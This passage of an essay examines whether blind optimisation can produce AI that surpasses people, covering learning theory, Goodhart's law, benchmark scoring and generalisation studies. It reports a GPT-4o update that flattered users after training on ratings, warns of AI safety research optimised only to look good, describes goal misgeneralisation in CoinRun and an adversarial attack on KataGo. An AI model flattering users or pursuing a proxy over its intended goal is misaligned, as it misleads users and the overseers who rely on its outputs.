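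The theorem also fits poorly with what language models already do. Choosing the next word is a human behaviour, and models predict it far better than chance when given thousands of words of preceding text. Supporters can answer that the difficulty appears only as situations become more complex. No finite experiment can refute that claim, but for the same reason the theorem does not specify a size at which learning must fail.

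Even a correct version of the argument would not settle whether machines can outperform people. AlphaZero beats the best chess players without playing as they do, and a system that solved every problem better than any human would fail a test of human-likeness.

Ibias (2025), in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, offers another proof of impossibility, arguing that any system trained by adjusting weights must forget earlier tasks when it learns new ones. The proof assumes that different weights always give different outputs, which is false. For instance, a system with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can first learn to double x₁ from examples in which x₂ is always 0, so w₁ becomes 2. It can then learn to triple x₂ from examples in which x₁ is always 0. The loss in these later examples doesn't depend on w₁, so gradient descent leaves it at 2 and the system forgets nothing. Forgetting is still a problem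 in practice, and engineers reduce it by mixing old examples with the new.

### Where selection gets stuck

Other results apply to natural selection and its artificial relatives in particular. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genome, and selection moves uphill on it. Suppose a genome has two bits:

| Genome | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

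If mutations change one bit at a time and selection rejects every change for the worse, a population at 00 stays there, on a local peak separated by a valley from the higher peak at 11. It could escape through a double mutation or by getting temporarily worse, as the network of Whitelam and colleagues sometimes did. A genome with thousands of sites also has many more possible mutations that might raise fitness.

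Even when fitness rises at every step, the path to a peak can be too long for selection to complete. Suppose that in a three-bit landscape, fitness rises from 1 to 5 along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and every other genome has fitness 0. The peak is only two flips from the start, but both short routes pass through a genome with fitness 0, so selection follows the four-step path. The longest such path has 7 steps with four bits, 13 with five, 26 with six and 50 with seven. With a hundred bits, it has more than 10²⁹ steps.

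*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) challenges biologists' usual assumption that populations can reach a local peak fairly quickly. It shows that on some landscapes with a single peak, a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time cannot reach the peak in a feasible number of steps. If a standard conjecture about computation is true, there are also rugged landscapes on which no evolutionary process, including one that sometimes moves downhill, can find even a local peak quickly.

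This limits how close selection can get to an optimum, but it also means that improvement can continue for a very long time. Kaznatcheev himself suggests that hard landscapes allow open-ended evolution. A system that never reaches the best possible design may still outperform humans.

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection can produce efficiently. He treats an organism's behaviour as a rule that assigns a response to each set of circumstances, and compares it with an ideal rule. Selection depends only on how often each mutant agrees with the ideal. A class of rules is evolvable if a population of reasonable size can get close to the ideal in a reasonable number of generations. Valiant proved that selection can find rules such as "respond if conditions 2, 5 and 9 all hold" when every set of circumstances is equally likely. But it cannot efficiently find parity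 rules, which depend on whether an odd or even number of certain conditions hold.

*The subset parity learning problem* describes a game against gradient descent that uses the same kind of rule. One player secretly picks some of n switches. The other chooses a network and a training scheme, then trains the network on random examples labelled by whether an odd number of the secret switches are on. Any wrong choice of switches, even one that misses by a single switch, gives the right answer exactly half the time, so selection cannot favour choices that are nearly right. The slope doesn't help either, because for large n it is almost the same whichever switches are secret.

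A hundred switches allow about 10³⁰ possible choices, yet a student who knows some algebra could find the secret one from little more than a hundred examples by treating each as an equation and solving them together. Here, understanding the problem clearly beats blind search. But the limit applies to the outer loop, not to everything it produces. A language model that has learned algebra and programming from other data can write a program to solve the equations, and its inner loop then succeeds where training on the examples would have failed.

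### A perfect learner that nobody can run

Mathematicians have also described an ideal general learner. Genewein and colleagues call it Universal AI and treat it as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

Its predictive half comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction assigns a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to every ℓ-bit program that could have produced the data so far. Suppose the data are 01010101, and a 20-bit program continues the alternation while a 30-bit program switches to ones from here on. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. If these were the only programs, the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025.

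Solomonoff induction learns any pattern that a computer can generate. If the shortest program for the process producing a sequence of bits is K bits long, the expected sum of the method's squared errors is at most K × (ln 2)/2, however long the sequence. For a program of 1,000 bits, that limit is about 347. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the method starts by favouring simple explanations instead of treating all sequences as equally likely.

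Marcus Hutter later extended the idea from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, weighs in the same way every program that could be generating its surroundings, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is defined so that no agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score, the average described earlier over all computable tasks.

No computer can run either of them, so real systems can only approximate them. Weighting the programs exactly requires knowing which ones will ever produce the data, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish or run for ever.

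Even an ideal learner such as AIXI is best only relative to its initial bias, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice of language can ruin the agent's performance. A language can be designed so that a very short program describes a world that permanently punishes any departure from a fixed routine. AIXI then keeps to the routine, however poor it is, and so never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist.

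### Brute force and the clock

Unlike AIXI, the universal search described earlier runs on real machines for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Achille and Soatto call systems "savants" if they solve problems by such brute force, without strategies they could use on other problems.

If the best program for a task is 100 bits long and runs for one second, untrained search may take 2¹⁰⁰ seconds to find it. A day has about 2¹⁶ seconds, so a solver that has to finish within a day needs to have learned about 84 bits of the program from earlier data.

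Achille and Soatto also prove that the saving from training cannot exceed the complexity of whatever produced the data. If a 50-bit program generated all the data, training can save at most 50 of those 100 bits, however many examples there are. Simple data are easier to learn, but a system soon learns all it can from them. Human writing seems to be a much richer source, since studies of text suggest that the information two bodies of writing share keeps growing with their length.

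These results assume a reliable checker. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that in most real problems, a system must also learn from limited data what counts as a good answer, and more computing time alone does not provide that.

### People face the same limits

None of these theorems compares machines with people. If all possible labellings of the two mushrooms are equally likely, a botanist also gets half of them right on average. People do well in the real world because evolution and experience have given them suitable biases, and the theorems don't rule out a machine with better ones.

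In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, requires time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. That result doesn't rule out a machine that beats human champions, because they don't play perfectly either and the machine only has to make fewer mistakes than they do.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes this reasoning further. Suppose a critic proved that no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP). Since Earth did produce such beings, either the assumption is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption, which a minority of computer scientists already do. Observation selection makes the unlikely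 event less absurd than he suggests, since only planets where it happened have anyone to discuss it. His argument applies more directly to claims that such beings are infeasible to produce at all than to Ingenia's problem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

Although their proof fails, van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs an argument that some feasible procedure will find it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this and accepts that the right inductive biases might never be found. A mathematical case against general superiority could start there, but it would have to identify at least one task for which people have a bias that no machine could feasibly acquire.

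## The objection that systems learn only what is selected for

Sceptics can make their strongest case without proving that such systems are impossible. They accept that iterated optimisation will improve whatever its target measures, past the human level if need be, but object that it improves little else. Ability is uneven where the target does not measure it, and more optimisation makes the strong parts stronger without filling the gaps. The bit string scored on only half its bits behaved this way.

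Plenty of evidence shows that the abilities a system gains depend on what it is selected for. It is harder to show that the system will stay weak at other tasks, because improving one ability can also improve another. A sceptic has to argue that these side effects are small, or that they don't extend to tasks nobody can score.

Some people who build AI systems take seriously the possibility that these systems learn only what is selected for. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described systems that excel at everything people put into a benchmark but never perform as well in the real world. He thought this unlikely, since reinforcement learning already generalises to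 some extent in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him and added that the areas where a model has worse judgement slow down the rest of the work.

### Sutton on prediction

Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson encouraged a great deal of scaling, but he is also a leading critic of next-token prediction, the target that language models are first trained on. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that predicting the next token is not a substantive goal, because a system that only predicts text has no effect on what comes next. He also said that this training provides no ground truth, since a model gets no feedback on whether what it said in conversation was the right thing to say. Patel objected that the model does predict what comes next and is then updated on its prediction error. Sutton replied that the token shows what the model should say, not what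 the world will do in response.

Suppose nine in ten posts on a medical forum recommend a useless remedy. A model gets the lowest loss on those posts by recommending it 90% of the time. Knowing that the remedy is useless does not lower the loss, because the ground truth is what people wrote. The model may still have learned from predicting the report of a clinical trial that the remedy fails, but training does not push it to act on that knowledge.

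Reinforcement learning adds some of that pressure. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he points out that the consequences of a step in mathematics can be computed, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

He and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, extended the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). They think the world is so much larger than any simulation that artificial training data cannot replace experience. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Someone would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate the right data for it. Their interviewer pointed to self-driving cars, which several companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep repairing the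 simulator when it failed to match real driving conditions. That is a good argument that the method needs a lot of human labour, but the engineers did make the simulator accurate enough for the method to work.

Sutton's objection counts against prediction as the only target, but gives little reason to doubt blind optimisation towards a better one. He and three co-authors argued that reward is enough, and his remedy for language models is to let them keep learning from experience. He also calls the forgetting of old tasks, which Ibias thinks unavoidable, "totally curable". His cure is to give every weight its own learning rate and to keep adding new, randomly initialised units to the network.

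In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) makes the more general objection that scale turns narrow intelligence only into "broader narrow intelligence". He notes that a large network stays the same kind of network even when a decision tree would solve the problem better. But a language model can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, so its fixed structure restricts it less than he suggests.

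### Traces of the target

McCoy and colleagues looked for effects of training models to predict text in cases where those effects shouldn't appear. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether models do better when the task, the input or the correct answer is common in internet text. One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding is mechanical, so the likelihood of the hidden sentence shouldn't matter.

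GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings. Others contained words from the instructions, such as "cipher" or "decode". Its accuracy also depended on the shift. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 scored zero at most of the 25 possible shifts when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when the prompt led it through the steps.

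A rough calculation shows how such mistakes arise. Suppose a model decodes the letters imperfectly, so that the evidence from them favours the right sentence over a famous quotation by only 1,000 to 1. If the quotation is 10,000 times as common in print, a model that weighs both facts will favour the quotation by 10 to 1. Weighing both reduces the loss on ordinary text, so the errors result from training that achieved its objective. If the model decoded the letters well enough for that evidence to favour the right sentence by a million to 1, it would favour the right sentence overall by 100 to 1. More skilled models should therefore make fewer of these errors, even though they still give weight to how common a sentence is.

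Later results fit this. McCoy's follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on shift ciphers. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. These scores were 34 and 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, so the gap between them grew by 7 points.

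These experiments are now dated, and a current model can write a short program that decodes any shift exactly. But the same tendency to give the usual answer could still do harm where no program can supply the right one, such as when a patient with common symptoms has a rare disease.

### When the proxy turns against the aim

A target that doesn't measure an ability merely leaves that ability alone, but optimising a proxy can damage the thing it stands for. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

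Suppose a chatbot's answers contain an amount x of reassurance. Users give the answers a rating of R = 6x − x²/2, but the answers' usefulness is U = 4x − x².

| Reassurance x | Rating R | Usefulness U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | −12 |

A little reassurance raises both the chatbot's usefulness and its rating. Usefulness peaks at x = 2, but the rating is still rising there, with a slope of 4, so an optimiser that responds only to ratings continues to x = 6. By then the chatbot does more harm than good, so less optimisation would have produced a better one.

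Something similar happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

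OpenAI could correct the proxy because the flattery was obvious once millions of people saw it. Some failures would be much harder to notice. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* warns against optimising AI systems to produce safety research that looks good to human evaluators. Checking such research directly would mean building a superintelligence and seeing whether the safety methods hold, which nobody could do safely.

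### Objectives that mislead

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further and argue that even a correct measure of success can mislead. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that rewards resemblance to the goal will discard them. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) gives the example of the vacuum tube, which early computers depended on. Its inventors weren't trying to build a computer, and anyone in the nineteenth century who funded only work that resembled computing would have passed it over.

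Their best-known experiment, in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the more successful ones. In one version, success meant finishing close to the exit. The other version ignored the exit and rewarded a robot for finishing far from the places where other robots, past and present, had ended up. In the harder maze, the way towards the exit led into dead ends, and Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times:

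| What selection rewarded | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (parents chosen at random) | 4 of 40 |

Rewarding progress towards the exit was no better than rewarding nothing. Robots in a dead end near the exit scored well, and any route out first took them further from the exit. The search for novelty soon moved beyond the dead ends because finishing in one again earned no reward.

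Searching for novelty works poorly when there are too many new things to do. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could do something new by wandering off into empty space. The search for novelty then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the direct search in 2.

The experiment is evidence both for and against the objection to blind optimisation, because the search for novelty is also blind, iterated optimisation. It succeeded because its target was different. Pretraining is somewhat similar, in that predicting web pages doesn't look much like proving theorems but turned out to be a useful step towards it. The argument works better as a warning to developers who train directly on scores for the abilities they want than as an objection to blind optimisation in general.

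### A delay or a lower curve

Today's developers do much of that direct training on verifiable tasks, where a computer can mark each attempt. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, proposed a "verifier's law". Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* paraphrases it as the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is roughly proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, AI's judgement, taste and strategy should lag behind its mathematics and code. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that hard-to-check abilities will follow a lower curve.

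Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, disagrees. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he says people who argue this way confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is "just a couple of years behind" on hard-to-check tasks. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and skills learned on easier tasks carry over. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

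The two views are hard to tell apart early on. The invented scores below compare easily checked tasks with two possible futures for hard-to-check tasks, one in which scores lag by two generations and one in which they follow a lower curve.

| Model generation | Easily checked | Hard to check, delayed | Hard to check, lower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
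| 4 | 80 | 40 | 19 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 22 |

The futures are identical for two generations and only five points apart in the third. Even if Todd is right, the gap grows from 15 to 40 points before shrinking, so a widening gap today is weak evidence for Ord. Fast improvement on some hard-to-check task is also weak evidence for Todd, because both columns rise quickly at first.

Tasks that are "hard to check" also differ widely. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual split between easy and hard-to-verify tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A drug trial gives a clear result but takes years and a lot of money, while experts may never agree about which of two eulogies is better. One reader of the essay expects AI to master tasks with clear but expensive results much sooner than the other hard-to-verify tasks. Ord and Todd could each be right about some kinds.

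Which tasks count as verifiable can also change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving 12 models spanning three years the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. The task would have looked unverifiable then, although the models were already making steady partial progress.

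### How the benchmarks keep score

Todd cites benchmarks for conceptual argument, research taste and law. Scoring a hard-to-check task requires finding some way to check it, and the resulting benchmark may measure only the part that can be checked. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the general problem that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean, closed tasks.

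His example from philosophy is LMCA, which contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models rate the arguments, and Epoch AI reports the score as the correlation between their ratings and those of human experts, multiplied by 100. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, who built the benchmark, loosely estimated in August that scores would begin to approach their ceiling within about a year (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

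Emery Cooper, the main expert, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers rated some of the same arguments and mostly agreed, and from this the team estimates that a perfect judge would score about 85. But the published scores cover judging arguments, not inventing them. A score of 85 would show that a model judges arguments as well as these researchers do, but no score could show that it judges them better, because a model would lose marks for spotting a flaw that all the raters had missed.

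The same team also wrote DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions, 407 of which have objectively correct answers according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of those right, while the best model on LMCA still scores well below the ceiling. Both Ord and Todd would predict that models would do well on the benchmark with an answer key first.

In TastEval, the benchmark Todd uses for research taste, models design experiments to improve a result, such as a small model's performance on a particular task, with as little computing power as possible. This skill is useful, but a computer can measure the result, so developers could train on it directly. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes the tactical taste needed to pursue a problem from the strategic taste needed to pick one, and TastEval mostly tests tactical taste.

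*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark with a confusingly similar name, comes closer to the second. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, and models then had to predict which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score within ten points of 50%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance despite excellent results on practical computer tasks, which is the pattern the sceptics predict.

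But the human standard is shaky, because the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the models had no such chance to discuss and revise their answers. If experts agree so little on their own, some of the gap between them and the models may come from what was said in a particular conversation rather than from a shared ability to recognise good research.

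For law, Todd relies on a benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe one task in which an agent reads the papers for a fictional $458 million takeover and writes a memo about contracts that the change of owner could affect. Experts wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for the memo, and the agent completes the task only if it meets all 57. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

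The test's scoring method exaggerates this rise. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the source of the November figure, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed 94.6% of the individual criteria. If a memo had a 94.6% chance of passing each of 57 independent criteria, its chance of passing them all would be about 4%. At 96.3%, the figure for the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, that chance would be about 12%. A small gain in quality can therefore nearly triple the headline score. Vals AI also warns that its current results are not comparable with those of the earlier version, from which Todd takes his zero. Between the two versions, Vals AI fixed faults in the software around the models, and Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet.

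AI models also do the grading, using the experts' criteria, and Grupen and colleagues note that developers can use each criterion as a reward in training. This supports Todd's point that verifiability comes in degrees, because a good checklist makes much legal work trainable. But it doesn't show progress on whatever the checklist leaves out. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that good lawyers may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. In his benchmark, several lawyers compare answers in pairs.

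Todd's evidence from creative writing relies more on human readers. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. This is good evidence that models can write prose people like, but it may not show that the prose is better, since users also liked the flattering GPT-4o.

### What would settle it

A better test would pair an easily checked task with a hard-to-check one from the same field, such as proving a theorem and choosing which theorem is worth proving. Developers would keep the tasks out of training, and several experts would grade the work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. The test would be repeated with each new generation of models. If Todd is right, models will reach each level on the hard-to-check task about two years after they reach it on the easily checked one, and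 the gap in scores will narrow as scores on the easily checked task approach their ceiling. If the delay kept growing instead, the results would favour Ord.

Developers could invalidate the test by training on its graders' preferences. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple fine-tuning can draw out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and suggests using this to build reward models. Such a judge would give developers a training target they previously lacked, but it would still be a proxy. The test would therefore need human graders whose ratings had not been used in training.

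Blind grading works only while the graders can recognise better work. Once models match the experts, a tie could mean that the two are equal or that the experts cannot see the difference. The evidence would then have to come from results, such as which research directions succeeded or which clients did better after following the advice. Many of those results take years to arrive, and developers who wanted to train on them would have to wait.

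## Does skill carry over to tasks outside the training?

A system that outperformed people at every task would have to do well at many tasks it had never trained on, because there are too many to train on and new ones keep appearing. Optimists expect training on enough tasks to produce this ability, while sceptics expect the system to become good only at the tasks it was trained on.

### Skill and learning

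François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew the distinction behind much of this debate in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from 2019. A high score at a task shows skill. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given the knowledge a system starts with and the practice it gets. For a single task, a simplified version of his measure is

efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + practice).

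A measure of learning ability has to account for built-in knowledge and training data, because with enough of either, developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, less than 4% of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, yet the best human players reach a very high standard. This difference matters for tasks where practice is scarce, or where nobody foresaw that a system would need any, but not to someone who just wants a strong Go program, since a computer can play millions of simulated games.

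Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace it to Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they already know. Fluid ability tends to fall with age while crystallised ability rises, so people too can be strong in one and weaker in the other.

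A fairly general learning procedure can produce game-playing programs that each have only one skill. The AlphaZero procedure mastered chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot play Go at all, because its inputs and outputs fit only a chessboard.

### Blind spots in a superhuman player

A program can also have weaknesses within the game it was trained to play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and kept KataGo's network fixed during the training. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

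The attacker's most effective trick was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the attacker's games and consistently beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Self-play had probably not exposed the weakness, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

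*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the trap, another trained repeatedly against new attackers, and a third program built with a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of games against the defended programs, mostly with new variations on the ring.

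People also have blind spots, but nobody can practise against an unchanging copy of a Go champion until they find one. The attack therefore doesn't show that KataGo is worse than people at Go as they normally play it. The failed repairs are stronger evidence that KataGo learns differently from people. A person who has lost to the ring once will look out for rings of any shape, whereas training on many examples of the trap protected KataGo mainly against similar ones.

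### Too easy to solve

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a much smaller case in which the training data are completely known. Aatish Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An ordinary solving algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop when the board was solved. He then trained a small language model only on these sentences to predict the next token.

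Bhatia tested the system on 3,000 new boards. It reproduced the teacher's solution move for move on 2,996 of them, solved two others differently and failed on two. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers.

He then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few needless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to output the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

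The reason is that he chose the boards by shuffling the tiles, which almost never leaves them near their proper places. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards in the training data probably included none.

Yet every solution in the data passed through a board one move from the end, and the model almost always made the right move there. A person who understood the puzzle could hardly finish a long solution without also knowing that the same move solves the same board when the puzzle starts there, but the model had learned only the first.

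Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this fault. Bhatia knew which boards to try because they were obviously easy. When a model is trained on much of the internet, it is far harder to guess which cases are missing.

Large models now make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, asks elementary questions, such as how many blocks are on a table, and includes four versions of each with different wording, objects or layout. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time. If that required getting all four versions right, and its errors were independent, it would have answered about 98% of individual questions correctly. This is much better than Bhatia's model, but still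 poor for questions this simple.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict its training data extremely well without finding the rule that produced it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted them very accurately for new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet.

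Newton's law makes that force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so doubling a planet's distance from its star should cut the force to a quarter. The forces the network predicted did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a strange formula that was different for each sample of solar systems.

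Planets' orbits can be predicted without Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and following the ellipse predicts a planet's next position well. But Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, which ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where their models tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. Next-token training had done little to make the models distinguish such positions.

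The experiment is a fair objection to the claim that good prediction must uncover the underlying cause. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which learned Newton's law from textbooks and can apply it when asked. The model in the experiment was trained only on orbits, where knowing about forces would not have lowered its loss.

### Keeping the skill, losing the aim

In all of these cases, the system became less able. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, describes a different failure. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. The researchers then put it somewhere else.

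The agent still ran, jumped and dodged competently in the new levels, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. In training, heading right had earned the same rewards as heading for the coin, as in the hypothetical maze with red doors.

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin fails the task its developers set, just as a clumsy agent that falls into a pit does. The first agent is potentially much more dangerous, because it remains good at getting what it pursues. Evidence that skills generalise is therefore not evidence that a system will use them for what people want. Moving the coin in just a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, although the researchers had to know which feature to vary.

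### What variety does

The best evidence for optimism is that many of these failures shrink as training becomes more varied. Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. In some games, closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

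An agent trained on a hundred levels can succeed by memorising details, such as when to jump in level 12. With ten thousand levels, it is easier to learn to jump whenever there is a pit ahead than to memorise every pit. Once the training sets were large enough, adding levels usually raised the agents' scores even on the levels they trained on, whereas one would expect those scores to fall if the agents were only memorising.

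However, the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. The variety of the training examples matters as well as their number. CoinRun is one of the 16 games, and no number of levels with the coin on the right would have shown Langosco's agent that the coin was the goal.

A DeepMind group went further in 2023 with AdA, an agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA trained in simulated three-dimensional rooms with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task had its own goal and its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, touching one object with another might turn both into a third object that the agent needed. AdA got several attempts at each task, so it could do better by exploring in the first and using what it found in the later ones.

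After training, AdA could work out new tasks that people had designed by hand within a few minutes, about as fast as human players. Its weights stayed fixed during this time. It learned from its memory of what it had just tried, an ability it had acquired through reinforcement learning. Agents also adapted better when they had trained on a larger pool of tasks. This is close to the evidence optimists need, because broader training improved the agents' ability to learn as well as adding to their skills. But the new tasks took place in the same kind of room, with the same physics and similar rules, and AdA could not have learned a task as different as reading a contract.

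Whether training a language model in one field improves it in others seems to depend on the training method and the fields involved. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics had gained little in other fields. When they trained the same base model on mathematics in two ways, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other fields, while imitating written solutions often made it worse. In the same year, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that models got better at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when trained on other fields. The models improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables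 only when trained on those tasks directly.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning transfers best to subjects the model has already partly learned. Pretraining can also transfer in ways few people foresaw. The forum essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of models that could translate between languages even though they were trained mainly on English text.

It is hard to tell how much a held-out task differs from the training data. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) argues that the held-out tasks in many studies look similar enough to the pretraining data for a model to succeed by filling in between examples it has seen. The essay proposes using games to measure learning, as the best-known benchmark in this area already does.

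### Games without instructions

Chollet devised the first ARC puzzles to test learning on tasks that need little prior knowledge. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

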